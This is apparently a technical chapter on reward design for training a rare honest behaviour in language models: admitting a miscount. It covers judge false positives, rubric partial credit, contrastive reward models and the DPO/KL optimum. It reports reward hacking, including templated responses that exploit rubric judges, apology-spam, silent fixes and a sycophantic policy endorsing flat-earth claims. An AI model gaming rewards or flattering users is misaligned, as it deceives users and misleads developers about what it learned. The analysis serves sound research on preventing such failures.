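The judge's probabilities could in principle rank eight letters that all lack the correction. The judge might give a 4% chance of "true" to a letter that mentions a revised number of days, and 0.1% to one that repeats the wrong number. In a rubric with nine other criteria, this difference would be far too small to matter. If the correction were the only criterion, GRPO would enlarge the difference to a full-sized advantage, along with any noise in the judge's probabilities. The benchmark pairs are weak evidence of whether the real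 differences or the noise would dominate, because they contain responses that differ in overall quality, not ones that all lack the same behaviour.

### When most positive marks are wrong

Suppose the judge flags 95% of the letters that contain the correction and 2% of those that do not. Out of 10,000 letters, 50 contain the correction, and the judge flags about 48 of them. It also wrongly flags 199 of the other 9,950, so only about 19% of the letters it flags contain the correction.

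The same judge does much better when the behaviour is common:

| Base rate | Share of positive marks that are right |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4.5% |
| 0.5% | 19.3% |
| 1% | 32.4% |
| 5% | 71.4% |
| 20% | 92.2% |

These mistakes also make training look better than it is. A perfect judge would mark at least one success in 4% of groups of eight, but this one does so in 18%. Most of the additional groups contain a single false positive, which receives the advantage of 2.65 that should go to a genuine correction.

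What the policy learns depends on which letters the judge gets wrong. If the errors are random, the expected reward is $0.95p+0.02(1-p)=0.02+0.93p$. Its gradient is 93% of the gradient with a perfect judge, so false positives add a lot of noise but do not change the average direction. Training becomes slower and more erratic.

An LLM judge is more likely to make systematic errors. Suppose 4% of letters contain a vague apology, such as "sorry for any confusion", and the judge mistakes half of these for a correction. The false positive rate is still 2%, but the policy can now increase its reward by apologising more often. If a separate parameter controls each behaviour, as in the one-parameter model of the previous section, the initial push towards vague apologies is about four times as strong as the push towards real corrections. Once half of the letters contain an apology, it is 26 times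 as strong.

Common measures of judge quality can hide this problem. For training, Tyagi and colleagues used a small judge that agreed with a stronger model on 91.4% of marks. The stronger model agreed with people on 95.4% of a sample. These rates are reasonable for an ordinary criterion, but a judge that always answered "no" would be right about the correction 99.5% of the time. Developers therefore need to measure the false positive rate separately, on responses that lack the behaviour. For more than half of the positive marks to be right here, the judge must wrongly flag fewer than one in 210 letters that lack the correction. Checking that takes a test set of at least several hundred of these letters, and preferably thousands.

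Since this judge flags only 2.5% of all letters, it is practical for developers to check every flagged letter again with a better model. If the second check had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first's, 92% of the letters that passed both would contain the correction. Both models may well wrongly flag the same vague apology, so the actual figure would probably be lower.

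### Partial credit

The main argument for rubrics is that developers can split a rare behaviour into more common parts and give partial credit for them, as the edit-distance and mathematics rewards did. When there is no known answer, somebody has to decide what counts as progress.

Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, asked experts to do this. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to rewrite questions as search queries, in groups of eight. Their simplest reward was 1 if the search found a document with the answer near the top of the results and 0 if it did not. A graded reward also depended on how high the answer appeared and how many results contained it, so it could distinguish a near miss in seventh place from a complete failure.

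For the expert rubric, specialists graded about 100 rewritten questions and explained their decisions. The researchers turned the explanations into four criteria: whether the rewritten question keeps the original meaning, retains important names and dates, is specific enough, and is well formed. A judge scored each criterion 0, 1 or 2. Before using the rubric in training, the researchers checked its scores against held-out expert grades.

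They measured usable groups before training, by applying every reward to the same searches. The last two columns show how often the search found the answer after training:

| Reward | Groups with a usable gradient | Answer in top 3 | Answer in top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original question) | – | 71.9% | 83.3% |
| Hit or miss | 6.5% | 68.0% | 80.8% |
| Graded search result | 41.4% | 71.9% | 82.0% |
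| Graded search result and expert rubric | 44.6% | 74.0% | 83.9% |

The graded reward increased the share of usable groups 6.4-fold and worked better than the hit-or-miss reward. But the resulting queries were no better than the users' original questions, and slightly worse for the top ten. Only the versions with expert criteria improved on the originals. They added few usable groups, so the improvement probably came from a change in which queries scored highly. Giving the rubric 15%, 30% or 45% of the total weight made little difference.

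This experiment is only indirect evidence about rare behaviours, because every rewrite failed in just 18.3% of groups under the hit-or-miss reward. Most of the empty groups therefore came from questions on which every rewrite succeeded, and much of the benefit of graded scores may have come from distinguishing good queries from very good ones.

### When a behaviour can be split

Partial credit works only if rewarding parts of a behaviour leads the model towards the whole behaviour. This often happens in mathematics, because a correct intermediate result helps with the next step.

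The correction in the running example is harder to divide into parts. Suppose 20% of responses use the right number of days. One in ten of those responses mentions that the number has changed, and a quarter of the ones that mention the change also say the earlier count was wrong, which gives the base rate of 0.5%. If the rubric rewards the right number, 83% of groups contain at least one response that earns credit. If training raised the share of responses with the right number to nearly 100% and the other proportions stayed the same, the base rate of corrections would rise to about 2.5%.

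But nine out of ten responses with the right number use it without mentioning the change. Rewarding them teaches the policy to fix its mistakes without telling the user, which is close to the opposite of what the developers want. Giving partial credit only to responses that mention the change would be safer. Only 2% of responses do so, but 15% of groups would still contain a rewarded response, compared with 4% if only the full correction were rewarded.

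Some behaviours have no partial form that a rubric could usefully score. For example, a model either keeps a secret or reveals it. Similarly, a rare harmful remark may appear in one response while the others contain no milder version for a criterion to penalise. Other behaviours have parts that a rubric could score, but a response can have every part without showing the behaviour. A joke, for instance, can have a set-up, a surprise and good timing without being funny.

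Basic GRPO spreads credit over the whole response. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) instead has a judge link each criterion to the reasoning step that meets or fails it. The method adds up the marks for each step, normalises the totals across the group and applies the result only to the tokens in that step. It does not create a signal for a step that none of the responses contains.

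Partial credit also gives the policy more ways to earn reward without completing the behaviour, and more criteria for the judge to get wrong.

### How policies learn to exploit a rubric

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tracked this process during training. They trained Qwen3 models on medical and scientific rubrics and evaluated them every 20 steps on different sets of questions. The inexpensive judge that supplied the training reward and a stronger judge not used in training both graded the same responses.

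With the 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, both judges' scores rose until around step 240. The stronger judge's score then fell from its peak of 31.2%, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On scientific questions, the stronger judge's score had fallen 21.5 points from its peak by step 600. The responses had turned into templates with repeated headings and placeholder lists, which met criteria about structure but had little content.

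The stronger judge can also be wrong, but a constant bias in either judge would not make the scores move in opposite directions. In nearly all the disagreements, the training judge gave credit and the stronger one did not. The reverse happened for at most 3.1% of criteria. This kind of systematic error does the most harm when the target behaviour is rare, because the policy can produce whatever fools the judge much more often than the behaviour itself.

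To make shortcuts less reliable, Yang and colleagues removed a random selection of criteria at every training step. All responses in a group faced the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stayed comparable. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the stronger judge gave these scores:

| Questions and training method | Highest score | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% |
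| Medical, about half of the criteria dropped | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Medical, POW3R | 31.0% | 27.0% |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science, about half of the criteria dropped | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout mainly slowed the decline. On scientific questions the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, so stopping training at the right time would have helped more. Removing similar criteria together worked better than removing them individually, because a near-duplicate left in place could keep rewarding the same shortcut.

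POW3R did worse than fixed weights here, although it had done better in the experiments by Tyagi and colleagues. One explanation Yang and colleagues suggest is that POW3R moves weight towards the criteria the policy is currently learning to exploit. Yang and colleagues ran POW3R only once under these conditions, on questions unlike the training data, so the two results do not contradict each other.

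Criterion dropout weakens the reward signal for rare behaviours. If training drops the criterion for the correction half of the time, half of the few successes get no reward for it. Developers could drop only the other criteria, which would also give this one more influence on the advantage.

*CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) instead revises the rubric as training proceeds. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt requested a sports broadcast script, but the rubric required only that the response be a script, and the policy returned a Python program. In the paper's experiments with a fixed rubric, a 7-billion-parameter model's win rate against GPT-4.1 reference answers peaked near step 100 and then declined.

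At each step, CARE compares the highest-scoring response with the reference answer. If the judge finds that the response has exploited a criterion, it rewrites that criterion or adds a prohibition. Breaking a prohibition reduces the whole reward to zero, so high scores on other criteria cannot make up for it. If the judge finds no exploitation, it looks for an important difference in quality and turns that into a stricter criterion.

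The win rate then rose throughout all 300 steps to 47%. On Arena-Hard 2.0, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the model scored 10.7, compared with 2.0 after training with the fixed rubric. The judge needed the reference answers to detect exploitation. Its decisions matched those of stronger models in 95.2% of cases with the answers and 65.3% without them.

CARE is less suited to producing a rare behaviour. If nearly every response breaks a prohibition, nearly every response will get a reward of zero, which will leave the group empty. If the reference answer contains a correction that the policy's best response lacks, the judge can add a criterion requiring one, but almost no group will contain a response that meets it.

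## How a reward model trained on contrasting pairs ranks responses that all lack the behaviour

To train a contrastive reward model, developers supply contrasting pairs of responses instead of writing criteria for partial success. The examples that show the behaviour need not come from the policy, so the policy's low base rate does not limit their number. The trained model can score any response, and it will usually give different scores to two responses that both lack the behaviour.

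### Where the pairs come from

*RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to get contrasting pairs from a single model by giving it opposite instructions. For each conversation, the researchers wrote two prompts that each included a short note, one asking for a harmless reply and the other for a harmful one. They kept the wording of the prompts as similar as possible so that the answers would differ in harmlessness and little else. LLaMA, an early open model with 7 billion parameters, answered both prompts, and the researchers labelled the answer to the first as preferred without checking it. They then trained a reward model on the pairs and used it to train LLaMA with PPO. They did the same for helpful replies and story outlines, starting from about 40,000 prompts for each task.

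The usual alternative, reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), samples two responses to the same prompt and has a language model pick the better one. The two are often about equally good, which makes the labels noisy. Another option is to skip the reward model and train the policy to imitate the answers to the positive prompt. GPT-4 compared the resulting policies, and RLCD won this share of the comparisons:

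| RLCD compared with | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Story outlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF, 7-billion model supplies the pairs | 84.8% | 85.4% | 78.5% |
| RLAIF, 30-billion model supplies the pairs | 60.3% | 47.8% | 35.9% |
| Imitation, 7-billion model supplies the answers | 69.7% | 89.5% | 71.8% |
| Imitation, 30-billion model supplies the answers | 64.5% | 74.9% | 62.2% |

Most of RLCD's advantage over RLAIF disappeared with the larger model, which was better at judging similar responses, though human raters still rated RLCD equal or slightly better. RLCD kept more of its advantage over imitation. The contrast between the instructions also mattered, since RLCD still won 81.2% of the harmlessness comparisons when RLAIF sampled both of its responses from the positive prompt.

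The labels are noisy because a model does not always follow its instructions. Only 54% of the 7-billion-parameter model's harmlessness labels and 68% of its helpfulness labels matched those of a separate reward model trained on human preferences. A follow-up, *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024), therefore has the model use the two prompts again to estimate how good each response is. It also replaces PPO with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the pairs without a separate reward model.

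A second way to make a pair is to edit one of the policy's own responses. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced one such method, CLAIR, in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*. They sampled Llama 3 8B's answers to 32,000 prompts and had GPT-4 Turbo improve each answer while changing as little as possible. They used the revision as the preferred response and the original as the rejected one. For comparison, they built one dataset in which a judge chose between two of Llama's answers and another in which a stronger model wrote the preferred answer from scratch.

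They trained Llama on each dataset with DPO and with a variant of their own, APO-zero. DPO only widens the gap between the two responses' probabilities, whereas APO-zero explicitly raises the preferred one and lowers the rejected one. The table gives the change in score, in percentage points, on a test of difficult questions where Llama started at 41.45%:

| Preferred response | DPO | APO-zero |
|---|---|---|
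| Minimal revision of Llama's answer (CLAIR) | +0.55 | +7.65 |
| Better of two answers by Llama | +4.00 | +4.65 |
| Stronger model's answer from scratch | −5.00 | −1.70 |

These figures are for the best of 18 checkpoints, so they are all biased upward. On a later version of the test, CLAIR gained 5.05 points with DPO and 5.95 with APO-zero, so the choice of training method may matter less than it appears to in the table. Training on the answers written from scratch still made the model worse with both methods. Like the revisions, those answers came from a stronger model, but they differed from Llama's answers in many ways unrelated to quality.

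CLAIR's revisions were meant to improve general quality. For a single behaviour, developers would ask the editor to add that behaviour and change nothing else. In the running example, the editor would insert a sentence about the miscount into a letter that the policy had written.

The two responses can also come from different models. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) used this approach to give assistants 11 personalities, including humorous, loving and deliberately harmful ones. For each personality, they wrote a constitution of about ten first-person statements. A teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered prompts with the constitution in its instructions. The student, an open model with 4 to 8 billion parameters, answered the same prompts without it. The researchers trained the student with DPO to prefer the teacher's answers.

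In a second stage, the student wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and was then trained to imitate them. To test how well the personality lasted, the researchers gave each student a conversation that began with an ordinary answer by the original model and asked it to continue. They used a classifier to identify the personality from the continuation. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, was between 0.66 and 0.84 after DPO alone and between 0.86 and 0.95 after both stages. The first stage changed the default behaviour considerably, but some of the published results depend on the second. General abilities changed little, except in the student with the harmful personality, which had learned to give subtly wrong answers.

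These experiments show that contrasting pairs can teach broad qualities and styles. None started from a behaviour with a measured base rate of around 0.5%, and only RLCD trained a separate reward model.

### The training loss and the ideal score

The Bradley-Terry model, which Lambert describes as the standard basis for reward models, assumes that every item has a hidden strength. The chance that item $a$ beats item $b$ is $a$'s share of their combined strength. If the strength of a response is $e^{r}$, where $r$ is its score, this chance is

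$$P(a\text{ beats }b)=\frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)}+e^{r(b)}}=\sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed preferences as likely as possible. With $y_+$ for the preferred response and $y_-$ for the rejected one, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(r)=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_+)-r(x,y_-)\big)\big]$$

*The relativistic discriminator* (2018) applied the same loss to telling real data from generated data, a problem with much the same structure.

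To find the score that minimises this loss, suppose that preferred responses to a prompt $x$ come from a distribution $p_+(y\mid x)$ and rejected ones from $p_-(y\mid x)$. In RLCD these are the same model under its two instructions. Take any two responses $a$ and $b$. A pair with $a$ preferred over $b$ turns up with probability $p_+(a)\,p_-(b)$, and the reverse with probability $p_+(b)\,p_-(a)$. Among pairs that contain these two responses, the share in which $a$ is the preferred one is therefore

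$$\frac{p_+(a)\,p_-(b)}{p_+(a)\,p_-(b)+p_+(b)\,p_-(a)}=\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p_+(a)}{p_-(a)}-\log\frac{p_+(b)}{p_-(b)}\right)$$

The logistic loss is smallest when the predicted probability $\sigma(r(a)-r(b))$ equals the true share. This happens for every pair of responses at once if

$$r^\star(x,y)=\log\frac{p_+(y\mid x)}{p_-(y\mid x)}+c(x)$$

The constant $c(x)$ can take any value for each prompt because the loss depends only on differences between scores. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) states this result as a theorem for a finite set of responses that all have positive probability under both distributions.

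The derivation assumes that the two responses in a pair are drawn independently, which fits RLCD and the teacher-student pairs. Pairs like CLAIR's break this assumption because one response is an edit of the other. The loss then compares each response only with its own revision, so the formula is at best a rough guide.

### Why responses without the behaviour get different scores

The ideal score measures how much more often a response occurs under $p_+$ than under $p_-$, not whether the response shows the behaviour. The score can vary a great deal among responses that lack the behaviour.

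In the running example, suppose the developers create $p_+$ by telling the assistant to point out any earlier mistakes, and $p_-$ by giving it no extra instruction. Four kinds of letter then occur with the following probabilities. The figures for $p_-$ are those assumed in the discussion of partial credit, and the figures for $p_+$ are new assumptions:

| Letter | No instruction ($p_-$) | With instruction ($p_+$) | Ideal score |
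|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats 47 | 80% | 4.0% | −3 |
| Uses 48 without comment | 18% | 2.4% | −2 |
| Mentions the new number but not the error | 1.5% | 0.55% | −1 |
| Points out the error | 0.5% | 93% | 5.2 |

With the instruction, letters that repeat 47 become about 20 times rarer, while letters that mention the new number become less than three times rarer. The second kind therefore gets a higher score, although neither kind contains the correction.

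The pairs, rather than a rubric writer, determine whether silently using 48 is closer to the target than repeating 47. If the instruction had suppressed silent fixes more strongly than repeated errors, the order would have been reversed.

The evidence for this order comes from the 7% of preferred letters that lack the correction. If developers cleaned the data by removing all of these letters, $p_+$ would be zero for every letter without a correction, and the ideal score of every such letter would be minus infinity. A real network would still produce finite scores, but their order would depend on how it generalised. A letter that mentions the new number would probably still score higher, because it shares some wording with a full correction, but the loss would not guarantee this.

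Even if developers keep these letters, they need enough of them. In 10,000 pairs, about 55 preferred letters and 150 rejected ones mention the new number without the error. Simply counting the four kinds of letter would then give an estimated score of −1, with a standard error of about 0.16. With 1,000 pairs, the standard error would be about 0.5, which is large compared with the gap of 1 between neighbouring kinds. A network can reduce this uncertainty by learning from similar letters and prompts.

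RLCD's theoretical appendix describes the same effect for responses of nearly equal quality. Yang and colleagues modelled quality as a number that varies randomly around an average set by the instruction. When the averages for the two instructions were three standard deviations apart, the instruction-based label was right for 57.4% of pairs whose quality differed by at most 0.2. A noisy judge that compared two responses to the same prompt was right for 52.8% of such pairs. Both figures are near chance, but a reward model averages over thousands of labels.

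### Eight letters without a correction

Suppose the policy writes eight letters and none of them points out the miscount. Six repeat 47, one uses 48 without mentioning the change, and one says the number has changed but doesn't admit the error. A perfect yes/no judge scores all eight as zero, so the group provides no training signal.

The contrastive reward model gives six scores of −3, one of −2 and one of −1. The mean is −2.625 and the standard deviation is 0.696, so GRPO calculates these advantages:

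| Letter | Yes/no reward | Advantage | Contrastive score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats 47 (six letters) | 0 | 0 | −3 | −0.54 |
| Uses 48 without comment | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0.90 |
| Mentions the new number but not the error | 0 | 0 | −1 | 2.33 |

All the scores are negative, but only the differences between them matter, so the constant $c(x)$ cancels out. The letter that comes closest to a correction gets an advantage nearly as large as the 2.65 a success would get under the yes/no judge.

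This mix of letters occurs in about 4% of groups. More often, a group contains only letters that repeat 47 and letters that silently use 48. About 83% of groups contain at least two different ideal scores, whereas the yes/no judge gives different rewards in only 4%. The reward varies between rollouts even when the behaviour is absent, and the gradient depends on that variation.

The graded scores barely reduce the advantage of a response that does make the correction. If the letter that mentions the new number is replaced by one that points out the error and scores 5.2, the replacement's advantage is 2.63.

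Some papers use "contrastive reward" to mean something else. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) samples several responses to each prompt from the model before reinforcement learning, scores them with an ordinary reward model, and subtracts their average score from the reward of each new rollout. It reports that this beat standard PPO by about 20% in human evaluations. The method would not help with the eight letters, because subtracting the same number from eight equal rewards leaves them equal, and GRPO already subtracts the group mean.

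### How repeated updates raise the base rate

Reinforcing a letter that lacks the correction makes corrections more common only if that letter has something in common with letters that contain one. In a simple model with the same proportions as before, the policy makes three choices in turn: whether to use the right number (20% of letters), whether to mention that the number has changed (10% of those letters), and whether to admit the error (25% of the letters that mention the change). A separate parameter controls each choice.

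The update from the eight letters above makes the model more likely to give the right number and include the mention. It also makes the model slightly less likely to admit the error, because the best letter in the group did not admit it. The first two effects are larger, so the base rate of corrections rises even though none of the eight letters contained one.

On average over all possible groups of eight responses, a small GRPO update with the contrastive scores raises the logarithm of the base rate about ten times as much as one with a perfect yes/no judge. About 90% of the increase from the contrastive scores comes from groups in which no response contains a correction.

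Most of this early progress comes from the choice of number, which by itself can raise the base rate only to the 2.5% calculated earlier. If every letter used 48, a rubric that rewarded only the right number would give them all the same score and provide no further training signal. The contrastive scores would still distinguish between letters, since 57% of groups would contain one that at least mentions the change, and training would reinforce those letters. Once half of the letters mention the change, 12.5% of letters are corrections and about two-thirds of groups contain a correction.

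Admitting the error is the last choice to improve. At first, a lone letter that only mentions the change gets almost the same advantage as a lone letter with a full correction, because GRPO standardises each group separately. Letters that only mention the change are three times as common, so the push away from admitting the error nearly cancels the push towards it. When both kinds appear in the same group, the full correction gets a much larger advantage. In a group with five letters that repeat 47 and one of each other kind, its advantage is 2.56, compared with 0.22 for the letter that only mentions the change.

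A real policy's behaviour is not divided so neatly. If the wording that leads to a mention were unrelated to the wording that leads to an admission, training could produce more mentions without leading to admissions. The simplified model shows how groups without a success can help, though they may not always do so.

### Where training ends under a KL penalty

The section on training gave the best policy under a KL penalty without proving it. The proof is short. For a penalty of strength $\beta$, define

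$$\pi_\star(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for $r$ and substituting the result into the objective gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\star)$$

The first term on the right does not depend on the policy $\pi$. The KL divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when $\pi=\pi_\star$, so $\pi_\star$ is the best policy. Inserting the ideal contrastive score gives

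$$\pi_\star(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_+(y\mid x)}{p_-(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Training thus multiplies the starting probability of each response by a power of the ratio. In the running example the starting policy is the assistant without the extra instruction, so $p_-=\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The result depends on $\beta$ as follows:

| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Repeats 47 | Uses 48 silently | Mentions the new number only | Points out the error |
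|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 18% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 73% | 21% | 2.3% | 3.6% |
| 2 | 55% | 21% | 2.8% | 21% |
| 1 | 4.0% | 2.4% | 0.55% | 93% |
| 0.5 | below 0.01% | below 0.01% | below 0.01% | above 99.9% |

At $\beta=1$, the two copies of $p_-$ cancel and the best policy is exactly $p_+$. The assistant then behaves without the instruction as it used to behave with it, so it still fails to admit the error in 7% of letters.

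Developers normally use a much weaker penalty, which pushes the policy beyond $p_+$. At $\beta=0.1$ the ratio is raised to the tenth power. This applies to every difference between the two sets of responses, whether or not it has to do with the target behaviour. If the instruction happens to make some stock phrase twice as common, the formula multiplies its odds by 1,024. (With GRPO the effective strength also depends on the spread of scores within each group, so these numbers are only approximate.)

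### The link to direct preference optimisation and distillation

DPO reaches the same optimum without a separate reward model. As D'Oosterlinck and colleagues set out, it defines the score of a response by how much its probability has changed since the start of training:

$$r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\,\big(\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

DPO puts this score into the Bradley-Terry loss and trains the policy directly. The loss is smallest when the score equals $\log(p_+/p_-)$ plus a constant, and solving for $\pi_\theta$ gives the formula for $\pi_\star$ above. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, DPO and reinforcement learning with a contrastive reward model would therefore produce the same policy.

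DPO trains only on the prepared pairs, so it doesn't matter how rarely the policy shows the behaviour. But DPO gets no feedback on what the policy writes during training. A reward model can keep scoring new rollouts, as long as it remains accurate on them.

Maiya and colleagues used DPO with $\beta=0.1$ and took their rejected responses from the starting policy. Training to the optimum would have exaggerated the difference between the students and the teacher by raising the ratio of their probabilities to the tenth power. The researchers stopped training before that point, and extra terms in the loss kept the students closer to the teacher's actual answers.

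Distillation means training one model to reproduce another's behaviour. When $p_-=\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\beta=1$, reinforcement learning with the ideal contrastive score is a form of distillation, since the objective simplifies to

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{p_+(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,p_+)$$

Imitating responses from the instructed model minimises $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_+\,\|\,\pi)$ rather than $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,p_+)$. Both divergences are zero when the policy matches $p_+$ exactly. When it cannot, imitation makes the policy spread its probability widely, because missing anything the instructed model might write is heavily penalised. Minimising $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,p_+)$ instead penalises the policy for writing things the instructed model would not, so it concentrates on the responses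 it can reproduce well.

Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, found this difference in a toy example and then tested the approach on language models. They used a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss to tell the answers of a teacher, GPT-5 Chat, from those of the student, and used its score as the reward in GRPO. After a first round of imitation, they kept updating the reward model while they trained the student. GPT-4o graded the results on 500 held-out user requests:

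| Student | Before training | Imitation only | With the contrastive reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (3 billion parameters) | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5 (14 billion) | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 |

The teacher scored 51.7. On three other test sets, imitation often brought little or no gain, while the contrastive reward improved every student. With an ordinary classification loss, which labels each answer separately as the teacher's or the student's, the smallest Qwen student scored 47.9 instead of 48.9.

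Updating the reward model changes what it rewards, because $p_-$ becomes the current policy. As the policy approaches the teacher, the ratio approaches 1 and score differences shrink towards zero, so the reward itself stops pushing the policy beyond $p_+$. However, the reward model can stop penalising mistakes that the latest policy doesn't make.

Ma and colleagues filled half of each reward-model batch with responses from earlier versions of the student. In their example with two kinds of answer, A and B, the teacher gives A 80% of the time and the current student gives it 20% of the time, so the ideal scores for A and B differ by $\log 16\approx2.77$. If earlier students gave A half of the time, mixing their answers into $p_-$ reduces the gap to 2.01 and makes the reward less sensitive to a temporary change in the policy. In experiments with two students of 7 and 8 billion parameters, including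 earlier responses improved average results by 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points over using only the latest ones.

If the developers can read the probabilities of both distributions, they can compute the score without a reward model by running the assistant on a rollout twice, with and without the instruction, and subtracting the log-probabilities. This is impossible when the teacher's owner provides only text, or when an editor wrote the preferred responses. *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* (2025) gives two practical objections to using such a ratio directly: the extra runs take computing time, and the ratio can take extreme values when the distributions are far apart.

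### Overlap and the order of the policy's own responses

The ideal score is defined only for responses that have some probability under both the preferred and the rejected distributions. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), an introduction to training generators against discriminators, notes that without this condition some examples never appear in training, and the discriminator's output for them is undefined. If every preferred response comes from a teacher with a distinctive style, a reward model can separate the pairs perfectly by style alone, without learning which of the student's responses are closer to the target.

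Ye and colleagues' results are consistent with this. When they left out the initial imitation stage for the 7-billion-parameter student, its final score fell from 50.8 to 49.7. They attribute the drop to a reward model that could tell the two sets of answers apart too easily at the start. Using one model with two instructions, or making minimal edits, keeps the two sets more similar.

The scores must also put the policy's own rollouts in the right order, but the usual test of a reward model, its accuracy on new contrasting pairs, barely measures this. In the running example, a model that detected only full corrections and guessed at random between other letters would give the eight letters no useful order. It would still rank 96.3% of new contrasting pairs correctly, compared with 97.1% for the ideal graded score.

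Published accuracy figures are hard to interpret. RLCD's 7-billion-parameter reward model agreed with people on only 52.4% of harmlessness pairs, barely better than chance, yet GPT-4 preferred the policy trained with it to the original LLaMA 82.8% of the time. The responses in the harmlessness pairs came from a different language model, so the test did not measure how well the reward model ranked LLaMA's responses.

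A more relevant test would use pairs of rollouts from the current policy that both lack the behaviour. People would decide which rollout comes closer to it, and developers would check how often the reward model scores that rollout higher. They would need to repeat the test during training, because the policy's responses soon differ from those it started with.

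## How contrastive reward models go wrong

A contrastive reward model learns whatever distinguishes the preferred responses from the rejected ones, and the target behaviour is rarely the only difference. Training then pushes the policy towards everything that raises the score, so a small flaw in the pairs can become an obvious pattern in the policy's responses.

### Learning who wrote the response

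One informal experiment, described on a developer's personal blog, shows how this can happen. The developer replicated the character training of Maiya and colleagues with Llama 3.1 8B and a sycophantic character, which flatters users and agrees with whatever they claim. As in the original work, GLM 4.5 Air wrote the preferred responses with a description of the character in its instructions, and Llama wrote the rejected ones without that description. After both stages of training, Llama endorsed users' claims that the earth is flat.

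The developer also trained a reward model on the pairs and used it for reinforcement learning. In the first run, the developer trained the policy to imitate the teacher's responses before starting reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its token choices are, fell from 3.55 to 2.03. Its responses became short and repetitive, and many opened with "A bold". The developer then skipped the imitation and raised the KL coefficient to as much as 0.1. The stock phrases disappeared, but the policy did not learn sycophancy.

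The developer concluded that the reward model had become a classifier of style. This is plausible, but it rests on one experiment, and the later runs changed both the starting point and the penalty. The penalty alone is an unlikely explanation because, as calculated earlier, a rare behaviour can still become common even at $\beta=0.1$. The post does not report how the reward model ranked pairs of Llama's own responses, which would have tested the conclusion directly.

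The formula for the ideal score shows what may have gone wrong. Let $p_T^+$ be the teacher with the character description, $p_T$ the teacher without it, and $p_S$ the student. The ideal score then has two parts:

$$\log\frac{p_T^+(y\mid x)}{p_S(y\mid x)}=\log\frac{p_T^+(y\mid x)}{p_T(y\mid x)}+\log\frac{p_T(y\mid x)}{p_S(y\mid x)}$$

The first part measures the effect of the character description. The second measures how much more typical the response is of the teacher's ordinary writing than of the student's, which has nothing to do with sycophancy. Almost every sentence has some features typical of the model that wrote it, so the second part can easily be larger.

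A reward model may learn almost nothing besides style if style alone produces a large gap between the preferred and rejected scores, because the gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss shrinks as that gap grows. If the preferred response is ahead by $m$, the gradient with respect to $m$ has magnitude $1-\sigma(m)$. This is 0.5 when the scores are equal and about 0.00005 when the preferred response is 10 points ahead.

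Such a score is nearly flat among the policy's own rollouts or varies for irrelevant reasons, and GRPO magnifies small differences into full-sized advantages. In the earlier group of eight letters without a correction, the ideal scores were between −3 and −1. If one of the letters that repeat 47 happens to open with a phrase typical of the teacher, and the reward model adds 4 points for it, that letter gets an advantage of 2.29. The advantage of the letter that mentions the new number falls from 2.33 to 0.83.

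Ye and colleagues succeeded with teacher-student pairs, but they wanted the student to write like the teacher in every respect, so they needed a score that identified the teacher's writing.

### How strong the pull of the source is

*Style over Substance* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measured this shortcut in a dataset where people had chosen between two descriptions of the emotions in a video. Seven models wrote the descriptions, and each pair came from two different models. A simple classifier identified which model wrote a description from its text 99.5% of the time. Another simple predictor, given only the length of each description and the model that wrote it, scored 65.8 out of 100 at predicting people's choices. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained with access to the video and sound scored 66.8.

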